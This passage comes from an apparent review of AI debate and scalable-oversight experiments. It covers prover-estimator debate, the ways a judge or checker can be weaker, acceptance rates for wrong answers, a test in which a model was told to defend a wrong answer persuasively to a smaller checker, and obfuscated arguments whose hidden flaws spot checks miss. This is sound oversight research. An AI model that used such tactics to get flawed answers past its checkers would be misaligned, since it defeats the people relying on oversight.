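Guan and Hou made the most direct attempt to test prover-estimator debate in practice. The small models they trained on the QuALITY stories played a version of this game. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. They also tried models with three and eight billion parameters, without clear improvement. In an example from the three-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

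Guan and Hou trained the estimator on verdicts that larger models gave on the smaller claims. The protocol provides no such verdicts, since the estimator is meant to work without knowing which claims are false. They acknowledge that they planted no hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. They attribute the failure to a basic mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, but their models couldn't write relevant subclaims, which makes the experiment a poor test of that explanation. It also provides little evidence about whether the method would defeat an obfuscated argument.

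### Different ways for a checker to fall behind

The experiments put the checker at a disadvantage in different ways, and each has its own unit of measurement.

| Disadvantage | How researchers can measure it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller verifier | Ratio of training computation | A larger verifier |
| A hidden text | Amount of text the judge can't read | Reading it |
| A time limit | Minutes per answer | More time |
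| A weaker judge | Difference in accuracy on a task | A more capable judge |

None of these can be converted into another. Nobody knows how many minutes of a person's time would make up for a thousandfold difference in training computation, and the answer would depend on the task. For example, a judge who can't read a story may still recognise a contradiction, but having the whole solution doesn't help a judge who can't follow the algebra.

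*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compares two of these designs. Hiding information from the judge does not weaken its reasoning. Using a weaker model as the judge captures other parts of the gap between the judge and the system it checks, but such a judge may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise. The difference between two current models may also be unlike the difference between a person and a superhuman system.

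Within individual designs, training broke down when the verifier was too small, judges did worse against more persuasive lone consultants, and weaker judges were easier to exploit. These trends don't support an overall forecast, because each comes from a few settings and adding an opponent can reverse the effect of a stronger advocate.

Harder questions add another kind of difficulty, even when the models stay the same. In simulations for *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, one model answered a question and another challenged the answer before deciding whether to accept it. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder and covers many subjects. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's original answer.

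| Answering model and checker | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 36.9% | 73.5% |

On the harder questions, the Claude checker's false positive rate roughly doubled, and its acceptance no longer indicated that an answer was right. But this doesn't show what happens as the gap in ability between the answering model and the checker grows. Sonnet's first answers were right 76% of the time on GPQA Diamond and only 19% of the time on the harder set, so the harder questions were too difficult for both models. The checker in the last row has the highest false positive rate, but it was much better than Haiku at telling right answers from wrong ones on the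 same questions.

In another test in the simulations, Sonnet knew the right answer to each GPQA question but had to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defences, or 9.1% when Sonnet was also told to be convincing and that its checker was a smaller model. Haiku had accepted 14.9% of Sonnet's genuine mistakes, though there were only 47 and they were probably on harder questions. Tests that instruct a model to deceive may therefore understate how often a checker accepts its sincere errors.

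None of these measures tracks the danger of obfuscated arguments, which can arise even when two debaters are equally capable. In the RSA-2048 example, a stronger opponent helps only if it can factor the number. When an argument depends on every step, its length relative to the number of steps the judge can check matters more. If one step is false, 20 random checks will find it 20% of the time in an argument of 100 steps, 2% in one of 1,000 and 0.2% in one of 10,000.

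More capable models can write longer arguments, while the number of steps a person can check stays about the same. Training on the person's approval would then reward arguments with hidden flaws as much as sound ones, even if the model hadn't detected the flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspect that training could often lead models to produce obfuscated arguments, because such arguments emerged naturally in the physics debates. But the debaters were people, and some were deliberately defending wrong answers, so those debates are weak evidence about what a model would learn.
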